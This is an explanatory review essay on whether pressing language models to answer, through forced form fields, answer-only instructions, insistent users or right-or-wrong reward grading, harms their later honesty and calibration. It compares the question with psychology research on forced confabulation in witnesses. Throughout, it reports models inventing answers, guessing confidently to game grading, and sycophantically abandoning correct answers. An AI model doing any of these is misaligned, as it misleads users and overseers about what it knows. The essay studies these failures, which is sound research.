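# Does pressing language models to answer damage their later honesty and calibration?

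## What counts as pressure, honesty and calibration in a language model

A large language model is a program that answers questions by continuing text, and it can produce a fluent answer even when it has no information to base one on. Developers train many models to reply "I don't know" when that information is missing, but an instruction, a form, a persistent user or a training procedure can keep a model from giving that reply. Psychologists have found that people forced to invent details of an event sometimes later remember those details as real, which they call the forced confabulation effect. No experiment has yet directly tested whether pressing a model to answer harms its later answers in a comparable way.

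In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 twenty customer-support tickets that listed details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but had only a note saying the call had not been transcribed in place of the transcript. When the model answered in ordinary prose, it never stated how the caller felt. When it had to fill in a form with a compulsory mood field that accepted only a fixed set of values, it entered a mood all twenty times. For instance, it entered "frustrated" on the basis of a high priority and three earlier contacts. The form also had a free-text field for a representative quotation, where the model wrote "no quote available" rather than inventing one.

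Suppose a manager returns to the same conversation an hour later and asks what mood the caller was in. The model might repeat "frustrated" as if someone had listened to the call, or it might withdraw the claim. Usman did not ask this question. *The Polite Liar* (2025) reproduces a real retraction, though from an exchange without a form. A commercial model gives the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM, then apologises when the user asks whether it is sure and points out that the model has no real-time access. The user had more or less supplied the right reply, so the apology could be honesty or just agreement.

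### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token that could come next. Software picks the top-scoring token or draws one at random, favouring high scores, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text.

This affects any question about a model's past, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". If the software has picked the top-scoring token at every step up to that question, all runs of the game reach it in the same state. With random selection switched on for the last reply, the runs can still give different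 numbers, so the number was not fixed in any run before the question. Similarly, a model's later explanation of why it put "frustrated" is new text computed from the current conversation, and is not by itself evidence of what happened earlier.

A model's context is the text it can refer to when generating a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, likens context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from training data. The Claude API does not store conversations between requests, so the programmer sends the whole history each time, and Anthropic notes that the earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude. An experimenter can therefore write an invented answer into the model's own turn and observe how the model responds afterward.

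A language model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn a context into scores for possible next tokens. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights again. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers, and each update makes the tokens of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The weights stay fixed after training, so even an insistent prompt does not change them.

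### Four kinds of pressure

Pressure to answer is anything that penalizes a model for declining or makes declining impossible. A forced answer is one that the model gives under this pressure or that an experimenter writes into the model's turn. Abstention means declining to answer or replying "I don't know".

The plainest pressure is an instruction. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put factual questions to two fairly small open models in many rewordings. Three of their instructions asked for an answer and nothing else; a fourth allowed the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Under the answer-only instructions, 36% of the questions that the models got wrong drew a confident error under every wording, and only 2% drew an admission of uncertainty and no correct answer. With the fourth instruction in the set, those shares became 4% and 32%. One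 admission was enough to move a question from one group to the other, so the design exaggerates the swing somewhat. Still, a good part of what looks like firm error under an answer-only instruction seems to be guesswork that the model will own up to if allowed. (Kim and colleagues call the confident errors that no rewording repairs "confabulations". The word more often has a broader sense: any invented answer that fills a gap in knowledge, whether or not the speaker believes it.)

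An answer format can have the same effect without any explicit instruction. In another of his tests, Usman showed GPT-5.5 a social-media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. When asked in prose how people had reacted, the model declined to say 98% of the time. When the answer format had a required sentiment field, it made up a reaction in all 40 trials. It chose "insufficient evidence" every time the form offered that value, so the problem was the lack of such an option rather than the form itself. Some software restricts each token to what the form permits, so the model can't refuse unless the form allows it. Where refusal is still possible, models differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the required format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill it in.

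However, removing the option to abstain does not always make a model invent an answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test in which models were asked two-way questions they had previously answered with "Unknown", but without that option. They got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore had usable knowledge in some of the cases where they had abstained, and forcing an answer in those cases is an improvement.

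User insistence is pressure applied over several turns. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026), the user contradicts a correct answer, confidently asserts a false one, repeats it, and finally appeals to an authority. This pushes the model to abandon a correct answer. A user who will not accept "I don't know" pushes the model to answer when it lacks the knowledge, so results from the first situation may not apply to the second.

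Pressure can also come from a training reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check the final answer, usually giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. An abstention gets 0, the same as a mistake. Guessing therefore has a higher average reward than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, the average reward for guessing is 0.1. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this argument about benchmark scoring in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also show that giving abstentions a score of *t* removes the incentive to guess unless the chance of being right exceeds *t*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for abstaining during training shifts the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

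Models also make up answers when they are free not to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes an open model that was asked to state a researcher's birthday only if it knew it, and gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Any claim that pressure damaged a model's honesty or calibration therefore needs a comparison with a model that nobody pressed.

### Where a forced answer can persist

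"Later" can mean three quite different things, depending on where the forced answer has gone.

Pressure may affect later answers simply because it stays in the conversation. Everything the user and the model write becomes part of the context for the model's next reply. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies whether a "Yes" or "No" in the model's earlier turn tilts its answer to a different question. Dutta and colleagues looked at what the user had said. They took 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had adopted a user's false answer, and asked the original question again. The model was right 16 times with the full history in place, and 42 times when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. In most of these cases, then, the Llama model could still give the right answer, but the earlier conversation interfered. They found no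 reliable difference of this kind in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested.

A forced answer can also go into notes that the model reads in a later session. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined logs of an agent, a model acting step by step in a simulated household, which had to write a diagnosis after each failed attempt and read it before the next. The simulator reported only that the attempt had failed, so the agent had to explain the failure with very little evidence. In one task it was supposed to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All fourteen of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulator restated the correct task at every attempt. Deleting the notes let the agent solve two of sixteen such stuck tasks on the first try, when it had previously needed seven tries for one and eight for the other. It failed the other fourteen with or without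 the notes. The logs come from gpt-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and the newer gpt-4o-mini always named the right object, so these logs are probably a poor guide to how often current agents go wrong this way.

The last possibility is that developers reward the answer or include it in fine-tuning data, which changes the model's weights. The effect can then appear in any later conversation, including those with other users.

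Pressure in one conversation cannot affect a new conversation that uses the same weights and no saved notes. In that sense, a prompt alone cannot do lasting damage unless someone later trains on the transcript. The size of the carry-over on each route is still unknown. Carry-over is the change in later answers that remains after the pressure ends, compared with a control that was never pressured. Measuring it within a conversation takes some care, because an earlier instruction to "output only the answer" is still in the context and may still affect later answers.

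### Honesty, self-knowledge, calibration and sycophancy

A language model is honest when what it states matches what it internally represents as true or uncertain, and truthful when what it states matches the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that honesty is always attainable, while truthfulness may require knowledge the model lacks. A model that repeats a falsehood absorbed from its training data is honest but wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Many studies therefore use the term more loosely, measuring confident errors and calling them dishonesty.

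Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, divide honesty into self-knowledge, which is a model's ability to tell what it knows from what it does not, and the faithful expression of that knowledge. A model can have self-knowledge and fail to express it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models just before the first token of a reply. They subtracted the score of the best token for beginning an abstention from the score of the best token for beginning an answer. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the difference was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time, so the models had some information about which questions were answerable. On 27% of the unanswerable questions, the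 difference still favoured answering.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Under the standard in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), an answer given with 80% confidence should have an 80% chance of being correct. A model is sycophantic when it changes or shapes an answer to agree with the user rather than with the evidence. Sycophancy does not always cause errors. If a model drops its own best answer to agree with a user who happens to be right, it becomes more accurate but less honest.

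A model that has to name the month in which a stranger was born might reply, "June, but that is a guess, about one chance in twelve." This answer is probably wrong, but it is honest and well calibrated, so it should not count as damage. Kalai and colleagues describe a reliable model as one that guesses when told to and abstains otherwise, much as people guess more in exams than in ordinary life. The compulsory mood field left no room for "this is a guess", so whoever designed the form surely bears some of the blame for the answer "frustrated".

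### The Brier score

The usual single number for judging stated confidence is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Here are five made-up answers.

| Question and answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
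|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia: Canberra | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chemical symbol for tungsten: W | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Longest river in Asia: the Mekong | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Year the Suez Canal opened: 1869 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| A stranger's month of birth: June | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.71, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.142. The forced guess about the stranger adds almost nothing to the total because the model marked it as a guess. If it had said "June" with a confidence of 0.9, that row would have added 0.81 and the score would have been 0.302, more than twice as bad, with the same three answers right.

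If the model instead states 0.6 every time, it is perfectly calibrated over this set, because three in five answers are right. But its Brier score is 0.24, worse than 0.142, because a constant 0.6 doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The score mixes calibration with self-knowledge, and it also depends on how difficult the questions are. If pressure makes a model attempt hard questions that it would otherwise have declined, its average score can get worse without any change in the model. A fair comparison requires asking the pressed model and the control the same questions and obtaining a confidence from both on every question.

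### Three possible harms

After a forced answer, a model might state more falsehoods with confidence, even on questions where nobody pressed it. It might become more sycophantic, giving way sooner when a later user pushes. Or it might lose self-knowledge, so that neither its stated confidence nor its internal signals separate what it knows from what it does not. The Brier score should catch confident falsehoods, but it can miss sycophancy if the test questions don't include a user's opinion. Testing for a loss of self-knowledge also requires examining the model's internal signals, because a model that has stopped expressing its uncertainty gives the same answers as one that no longer represents it. Further training could reconnect the internal signal to the output only if that signal still exists.

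## Experiments on people who were made to invent answers

Police interviewers sometimes press witnesses to answer questions about things they never saw. In 1998 the psychologists Ackil and Zaragoza published an experiment on how this affects memory, and later research on the forced confabulation effect mostly follows their procedure. They looked for a harm that resembles a loss of self-knowledge, in which people can no longer tell details they invented from details they saw.

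### The original experiment

Ackil and Zaragoza showed a nine-minute clip from the film *Looking for Miracles* to children aged 6 to 7, children aged 8 to 10, and college students. The clip contained a birthday celebration, a boat trip and an altercation. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) reports that some questions in the interview that followed were unanswerable because they concerned details that clearly did not occur in the clip. One group had to answer every question and guess when in doubt, while the control group had to answer honestly and only when certain.

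A week later everyone took a source test. For each detail, the experimenters asked whether the person remembered discussing it in the interview and whether they remembered seeing it in the clip. Suppose a child had to name the colour of a hat that nobody in the clip wore, and said "green". The correct answers on the test are that the green hat came up in the interview and that it was not in the clip. Claiming to have seen it in the clip counts as a false memory.

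People in all three age groups claimed to have seen some of the details they had invented, but the effect was considerably smaller in the college students than in the children. Riesthuis and colleagues, who later wrote the main meta-analysis of this research, could not obtain the statistics they needed from the 1998 paper. They therefore had to judge the age pattern from a chart, and their meta-analysis leaves out the experiment that began this line of research.

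Researchers usually explain the effect by source monitoring, which means judging where a memory came from. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023), in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, summarise the theory that people infer a memory's source from its qualities. Memories of real events tend to contain sights, feelings and surroundings, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. A child who pictures a green hat to answer the question may create a memory with some of the qualities of a memory of a real event. If the child later recalls the picture but not the effort of making it up, the hat will seem to have come from the clip.

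### Confirming feedback

In 2001 Zaragoza and colleagues tested whether the interviewer's reaction to a forced answer makes a difference. The interviewer either told the participant that the answer was correct or just repeated it and said "O.K." A week later, participants who had received the confirmation had more false memories of their inventions and were more confident in them. The difference remained one to two months after the interview. In 2007 Hanba and Zaragoza found that confirmation also made people repeat the same invention more often, produce it faster and express fewer doubts about it.

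The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Riesthuis and colleagues found four papers on feedback, containing five experiments, and could calculate an effect size for only one experiment. The effect was in the same direction in all four papers.

Part of the change may also be reasonable. An interviewer who says "that's right" appears to know what happened, so a participant has some grounds for believing the answer afterward. But in the source test participants report what they saw, and the interviewer's approval is no evidence about that. Someone who remembered perfectly where each belief came from could believe there had been a green hat and still deny having seen it.

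### Whole invented events

Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) tested whether people who were forced to make up an entire event, rather than a single detail, would also come to remember it. In their video, a camp counsellor stands up to make an announcement, loses her balance, falls and knocks food off the table, and the camp leader scolds her. The interviewer falsely told participants that somebody had played a prank on her, then made them say what the prank was, who had played it and how.

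One week later, Chrobak and Zaragoza gave a recognition test, in which participants say whether particular events were in the video. They warned some participants that the test would include questions about events that had not happened. When warned and unwarned participants were combined, those who had invented a prank said it was in the video more often than the controls did. Among warned participants alone, there was no reliable difference.

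The result was much clearer after eight weeks, when Chrobak and Zaragoza asked participants to recall the video in their own words. People who had invented a prank included it in their accounts, whether or not they had received a warning. Even some who had rejected the prank at one week reported it.

Both the delay and the type of test had changed, so the 2008 results alone don't show that the delay was responsible. In 2013, Chrobak and Zaragoza found the effect at six weeks with free recall in one experiment and with recognition in another, which makes the delay the likelier cause. Hardly anyone else has tested long delays, though. Riesthuis and colleagues found no difference between studies that waited less than a week and those that waited a week or more (p = 0.89), but only one of the studies they pooled had waited longer than seven days.

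Source monitoring suggests that time should matter because the features that would identify a memory as an invention become harder to recover as the memory fades. Fuzzy-trace theory, which Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues also describe, makes a similar prediction for a different reason. It holds that people store the exact details of an experience separately from its general meaning, and that the details fade faster. Someone might forget making up a prank but still remember the general idea that the counsellor fell because of one.

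Chrobak and Zaragoza also propose the explanatory role hypothesis, which holds that people are more likely to absorb an invention into memory if it helps to explain what they saw. An invented prank, for example, explains why the counsellor fell, while an invented logo on somebody's shirt explains nothing. If this hypothesis is right, the most persistent inventions would be those that make the story more coherent, and listeners would also be least likely to question them.

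The interviewer supplied the prank, however, and the participants filled in only the particulars. In *Forced confabulation more strongly influences event memory if suggestions are other-generated*, Pezdek, Lam and Sperry (2009) studied forced answers to unanswerable questions about a five-minute crime video. A week later, people were more likely to repeat an answer if the question had suggested it than if they had made it up themselves. Some of the apparent effect of invention in the prank experiment may therefore come from the interviewer's suggestion.

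### Invention and denial at three ages

*The Development of Differential Mnemonic Effects of False Denials and Forced Confabulations* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2014) reports a more demanding experiment with 170 people: 58 children aged 6 to 8, 55 children aged 10 to 12, and 57 adults. Everyone watched a six-minute video in which an electrician does some jobs in an empty house and steals things. After some memory ratings and two computer games, an interviewer asked five questions about real details and three about details not in the video, such as a pet in the living room.

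One group was told not to guess and could leave questions unanswered. A second group had to answer every question, and a third had to deny everything, for instance by replying that the man did not steal anything. Otgaar and colleagues also paired up the participants and gave the two members of each pair different false questions. A week later, both members answered source questions about both sets, in case one set of false details was easier to believe.

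At the second session, a new experimenter told everyone that the first one had made some mistakes and had asked about things that were not in the video, so participants had little reason to repeat an answer just to appear consistent. The youngest children in the forced group still claimed to have seen an average of 1.67 of the three false details, compared with 0.75 for children of that age who could decline and 0.95 for those who had to deny everything. Forcing made no reliable difference among the older children and the adults.

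The adult result resembles that of the prank experiment, where adults who had been warned also resisted their inventions after a week. The adult result is not strong evidence that adults are immune, because each of the three groups had only about nineteen adults and a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

Forcing also had no detectable effect on false details that the interviewer had not asked about. *The impact of fabrication on recognition memory* (2022) reports a similar result from an experiment with word lists. Participants read out lists of related words, such as "symphony", "piano" and "orchestra", each pointing to an unlisted word, in this case "music". One group then had to pretend to have read two more words that fitted the list. These participants later falsely remembered the words they had made up, but they were no more likely to falsely remember unlisted words such as "music".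 In both experiments the damage was confined to the invented items, and there was no sign that people had become less accurate in general.

False denials had a different effect. When asked a week later whether they had discussed each of five real details with the first experimenter, participants in the denial group wrongly said no an average of 0.27 times, compared with 0.05 for those who could decline to answer and 0.12 for those who had to answer everything. Their memory of the video itself was no worse. Otgaar and colleagues describe the denial group as "highly inclined" to deny the conversations, but that seems rather strong because the group made only about one such error per four people.

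The finding has still held up fairly well. A 2022 review, *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory*, calls it denial-induced forgetting and describes it as a recurrent result. A few of the reviewed studies also found worse memory of the event, apparently when lying took more emotional involvement or mental effort. What people are pressed to say therefore seems to determine what they later get wrong, since inventing an answer can add details to their memory of the event, while denial mostly weakens their memory of the interview.

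### The average effect

To combine experiments that count false memories in different ways, Riesthuis and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two group averages in units of the typical spread within the groups:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the average numbers of false memories in the two groups. SD is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of scores in both:

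SD = √[((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

For example, the two groups of the youngest children in Otgaar's study averaged 1.67 and 0.75, with standard deviations of 1.03 and 0.72. If the groups were the same size, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.89, and g is the difference between the averages, 0.92, divided by 0.89, or roughly 1.0.

The literature search found 8,240 articles. Nineteen studies met the criteria, and twelve of these had usable data, providing 25 effect sizes from 1,387 people. The average effect size was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.00. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person from the forced group has a 67% chance of reporting more invented details than a randomly chosen person from the control group.

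A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the average effect. Riesthuis and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range expected to contain the true effect in a new study, which ran from −0.84 to 2.05. The average effect is probably real, but the effect in a new experiment could be very large, zero, or in the opposite direction. About 92% of the variation among the results reflected real differences between them rather than chance, so it matters a good deal which results went into the average.

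| Results included | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| Forced invention against a control | 16 | 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.20 |
| Forced against voluntary invention | 9 | −0.36 | −0.60 to −0.12 |
| Same people, different questions | 7 | 1.12 | 0.55 to 1.70 |
| Different groups of people | 18 | 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.70 |
| Children | 6 | 0.76 | −0.01 to 1.53 |
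| Adults | 19 | 0.53 | 0.08 to 0.97 |

The overall figure of 0.61 combines two kinds of comparison. Sixteen of the results compare forced inventions with a control, either people who did not have to answer or details that nobody had asked about. The other nine compare forced inventions with inventions that people offered freely. The figure of 0.87 is the most relevant to whether forced invention produces false memories, but it comes from only 308 people, and its prediction interval includes zero, running from −0.18 to 1.93.

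The average also depended on the statistical method. Riesthuis and colleagues had planned a simpler analysis that treats every effect size as independent, which gave 0.39. They preferred the model that gave 0.61 because several effect sizes often came from one study. That seems the right choice, because the simpler analysis probably gave too much influence to the three studies of voluntary invention. Those studies contributed nine of the 25 results, all compared with freely offered answers.

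The age difference from the 1998 experiment did not appear clearly in the pooled data. The average effect was larger for children than for adults, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The meta-analysis had only six effect sizes for children and did not include the 1998 results, so it could hardly settle whether the effect differs with age.

### Why voluntary inventions seem to last longer

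The negative figure in the table means that people were more likely to keep an invented answer when they could have said "I don't know" than when they were forced to answer. This is surprising at first sight, because if forcing people to invent answers damages their memory, we would expect them to keep the forced answers more often.

Pezdek, Sperry and Owens found in *Interviewing witnesses* (2007) that people were less likely to repeat invented answers they had been forced to give than ones they had given voluntarily. Their participants watched a crime video and answered 16 answerable questions and 6 unanswerable ones, such as a question about the logo on a suspect's shirt that had no logo. Only one of the two groups could reply "don't know". A week later, both groups answered the same questions again, and everyone could reply "don't know".

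Selection could produce this result without any difference in how memory works. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and in each group 30 people vaguely think they saw a logo and 70 have no idea. Only the 30 answer in the group that can decline, while all 100 answer in the forced group. Suppose also that, a week later, 60% of the people with a vague impression repeat their answer, compared with 20% of the people who were purely guessing.

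| Made-up example | Could decline | Had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at the first interview | 30 | 100 |
| Repeated by people with a vague impression | 18 | 18 |
| Repeated by people who were guessing | 0 | 14 |
| Share of first answers repeated | 60% | 32% |
| False reports a week later | 18 | 32 |

In this example, forcing people to answer adds 14 false reports to the 18 that would have existed anyway, without weakening anyone's false memory. Because most guesses fade, it also lowers the average persistence, so a researcher who follows only the answers would conclude that voluntary inventions last almost twice as long.

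Riesthuis and colleagues make a closely related criticism of the real studies. Pezdek and her co-workers excluded many people in the voluntary group from the analysis because they had not invented anything at the first interview. Those people are needed to measure what forcing adds. Riesthuis and colleagues conclude that the comparison is unlikely to give a valid estimate of the forced confabulation effect. They also rated eight of the nine effect sizes as coming from lower-quality studies.

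Selection may not be the whole explanation. People who have to invent an answer may remember inventing it, which would help them reject it later. The 2009 experiment by Pezdek and colleagues gives this some support. All the answers it compared were forced, so people could not have filtered out the weak ones by declining to answer, yet they still repeated their own inventions less often than the suggested answers. They may have recognised their inventions, or the suggested answers may just have been more believable.

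Source monitoring theory is not enough to choose between these explanations. Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that forced inventions become false memories because inventing them adds vivid detail, and that voluntary inventions last longer because they contain even more of it. Both may be true, but the theory could also have explained the opposite result, since the effort of a forced invention might either enrich the memory or mark it as made up. In a better test, everyone would rate how plausible their answer is before learning whether they may decline, and researchers would then compare equally plausible answers from the two groups.

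Whatever the reason for the difference, the 2007 experiments don't support pressing witnesses. Pressure reliably increased the number of false details people reported, without increasing correct recall. When people gave the same answer to an unanswerable question on both occasions, they were also more confident the second time, whether or not they had been forced to give the first answer. They had learned nothing new about the video in the meantime, so their calibration had worsened, though apparently from repeating an answer rather than from the pressure.

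### What the question contributes

An unanswerable question such as "What game console was in the house?" contains false information even if nobody answers it, because it implies that there was a game console. Psychologists have known for decades that misleading information after an event can alter people's reports of it. They call this the misinformation effect. In the standard experiment, as Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues describe it, participants watch an event such as a burglary and then read an account of it that contains false details. They later report some of these details as part of what they saw, even though no one forced them to invent anything.

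This is a serious problem for some of the experiments in the meta-analysis. These experiments measure the effect of forcing within the same people, by comparing false details that a person had to invent with false details that first appear in the final test. Such comparisons gave the largest average effect, 1.12. But the person has already heard a question about the invented details and had to answer it, so the comparison combines the effect of hearing the question with the effect of being forced to answer.

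Comparing separate groups avoids this if both groups hear the same questions and only one has to answer them. The average effect in these comparisons was 0.32, with a confidence interval that included zero. Riesthuis and colleagues conclude that these comparisons showed "no sign" of the forced confabulation effect, and that the effect may be partly a misinformation effect.

Their own tables suggest that this is too pessimistic. Half of the 18 results from separate groups compare the forced group with people who invented answers voluntarily. These average −0.36, and Riesthuis and colleagues themselves consider the comparison unfair. The other nine compare the forced group with a control and should average roughly 0.7, given that all 16 control comparisons average 0.87 and the seven within-person ones average 1.12. This estimate ignores how the meta-analysis weights the studies, so the true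 figure could be rather different. Still, the low average for separate groups seems to be due in large part to the comparisons with voluntary inventions.

There is direct evidence that the question itself, even without a forced answer, causes some of the later false reports. Riesthuis and colleagues re-examined the 2014 experiment by Otgaar's group and a 2005 experiment by Shapiro and Purdy, both of which included control groups that did not have to answer. Even these groups were more likely to report false details that an interviewer had already asked about than false details that were new to them.

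In the 2014 experiment, the youngest children who could decline to answer still claimed to have seen, on average, 0.75 of the three false details they had heard about, and forcing raised this to 1.67. So a little under half of the false memories in the forced group would probably have occurred anyway, because of the question or because young children sometimes say yes to things they did not see. The difference of 0.92 is the better estimate of the effect of forcing. For adults, the same comparison shows no reliable effect.

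Without the free group, researchers would have attributed all 1.67 to forcing. They could make the same mistake with language models, because a prompt that demands an answer usually also implies that one exists.

### How secure the finding is

Published experiments can give a false impression if researchers leave failed ones unpublished. Riesthuis and colleagues asked researchers for unpublished data, received none, and took this as a sign that publication bias was probably a minor issue. This is weak evidence, because people who have abandoned a study do not always answer such requests. At least one null result appears outside the journals, in an abstract in a 2015 university conference programme, *Complete Schedule*. In that experiment, conducted with a crime video, forcing people to answer had no effect on their final free recall.

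Riesthuis and colleagues also checked whether nonsignificant results were missing from a set of 33 published p-values, 30 of which were significant. Their method estimates what share of all the tests researchers ran, published or not, were significant. If that share is much lower than the share in print, nonsignificant results have probably gone unpublished. The estimate was 89%, close to the 91% in print, but its confidence interval ran from 27% to 99%, so there could be almost no missing results or a great many.

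Most of the experiments also use much the same design, in which participants watch a video of a crime and return a week later. According to *The Impact of Emotion and Sex on Fabrication and False Memory Formation*, people are more likely to absorb misinformation about negative events than about neutral or positive ones, so relying on crime videos could exaggerate the effect. The 2022 word-list experiment, however, found false memories with much simpler material. It appeared after Riesthuis and colleagues had closed their search in January of that year, so it adds a little independent support.

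Riesthuis and colleagues called for a direct replication of the 1998 experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance. A PubMed search finds no such replication from 2023 onward, but PubMed mainly indexes biomedical research and does not cover every psychology journal. The evidence best supports a fairly narrow claim, that some people who had to invent a detail later report having seen it, and that young children and people whose answers were confirmed are probably the most susceptible. It remains uncertain how much of this effect in adults comes from the forcing when the control group has heard the same questions.

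## Reasons to expect the same in models, and reasons to doubt it

Psychologists explain the forced confabulation effect by the way people store an event and gradually lose its details. Language models have no memory of that kind, so a similar effect on a model's later answers would need another cause. The three main candidates are that grading answers as right or wrong rewards guessing, that a model's next words tend to fit its previous ones, and that an unfounded answer is evidence that the speaker tends to bluff.

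### The incentive to guess

Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model's beliefs, because some answer must have a chance of being right. They also checked ten widely used benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that might give any credit for admitting uncertainty.

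A penalty for mistakes changes the calculation. Suppose developers want a model to answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*. They can give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. The average score for guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than *t*. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the 30% guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and abstaining is much better. (The 2025 version of the argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, misprints this penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above a two-thirds chance. The published version has 3.)

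Kalai and colleagues also tested whether a model responds to the grading rule. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, first with no rule and then with a statement that only correct answers would earn credit.

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Only correct answers earn credit | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the scoring rule, 43% of the model's answers were right. With it, the model answered many more questions, but only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. The model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, which requires some ability to predict its own errors. The same weights produced both sets of answers, so the guessing depended on the scoring rule, and nothing suggests that the model came to believe its guesses.

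Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't reward false confidence in itself. If the grader checks only the final answer, "June, about one chance in twelve" and "June, definitely" get the same score. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could be wrong every time and still be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0% confidence in every answer. The grading therefore rewards guessing, but a model could guess and be entirely honest that it was guessing. In practice, though, many benchmarks use language models as judges, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, so a long bluff can score higher than a plain guess.

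The incentive argument does give a reason to expect one lasting effect. Developers choose models and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so a habit of guessing could become part of the weights and persist when nobody is grading. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, how much credit they would get for declining to answer. The models declined more often as the credit rose. But when declining earned 0.75 or 0.9 of the credit for a correct answer, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. The models may have kept a habit of guessing from training, though a model that overestimates its own knowledge would score just as badly.

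### Fitting what came before

A model generates text that continues what came before, including anything it has invented. Writers who state something as fact usually go on treating it as true, and models learn from their writing. If a model's earlier reply described a caller as "frustrated", a later summary calling the same person calm would be an odd continuation. An invention could therefore affect later answers even if the model has nothing like a memory of the call.

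*Written Once, Read Differently* tests this by writing "Yes" or "No" into the model's turn after a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asking a related question, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. The first answer shifts the second, even though the two versions of the conversation differ by a single token and neither includes an instruction to be consistent. If the same happens with invented facts, one invention could lead to others that support it, which researchers call snowballing.

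It is reasonable for some earlier answers to influence later ones. An answer based on knowledge is useful evidence for the next question, and calling chess a sport at least indicates how the speaker uses the word. But a forced answer about an untranscribed call contains no information about the caller, so the model should be as uncertain about the caller's mood afterward as it was before.

However, the context also shows that the transcript was missing and the field was compulsory. A conversation in which someone is told to guess, guesses, and is later asked a serious question could easily continue with "I was only guessing". Conditioning on the conversation can therefore lead a model to retract its guess or to repeat it, and the argument doesn't establish which is more likely.

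Models have differed in how they handle a false premise, so we should not assume that a model will simply go along with whatever its context implies. In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) told models to use information from an "Examples" section that did not exist. With this instruction, Google's PaLM 2 scored 7% higher on trivia questions than without it, while Gemini Pro scored 64% lower. Taveekitworachai and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals, since Gemini Pro sometimes pointed out that the section was missing. Both models are long out of date, and the experiment did not test their later answers.

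### What kind of speaker bluffs

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that language models learn to simulate personas because doing so helps them predict text. It defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. For example, if someone on a web forum has confidently invented one statistic, their next one is probably doubtful too. A model that has learned this pattern might follow one bluff in a conversation with more, even on unrelated subjects.

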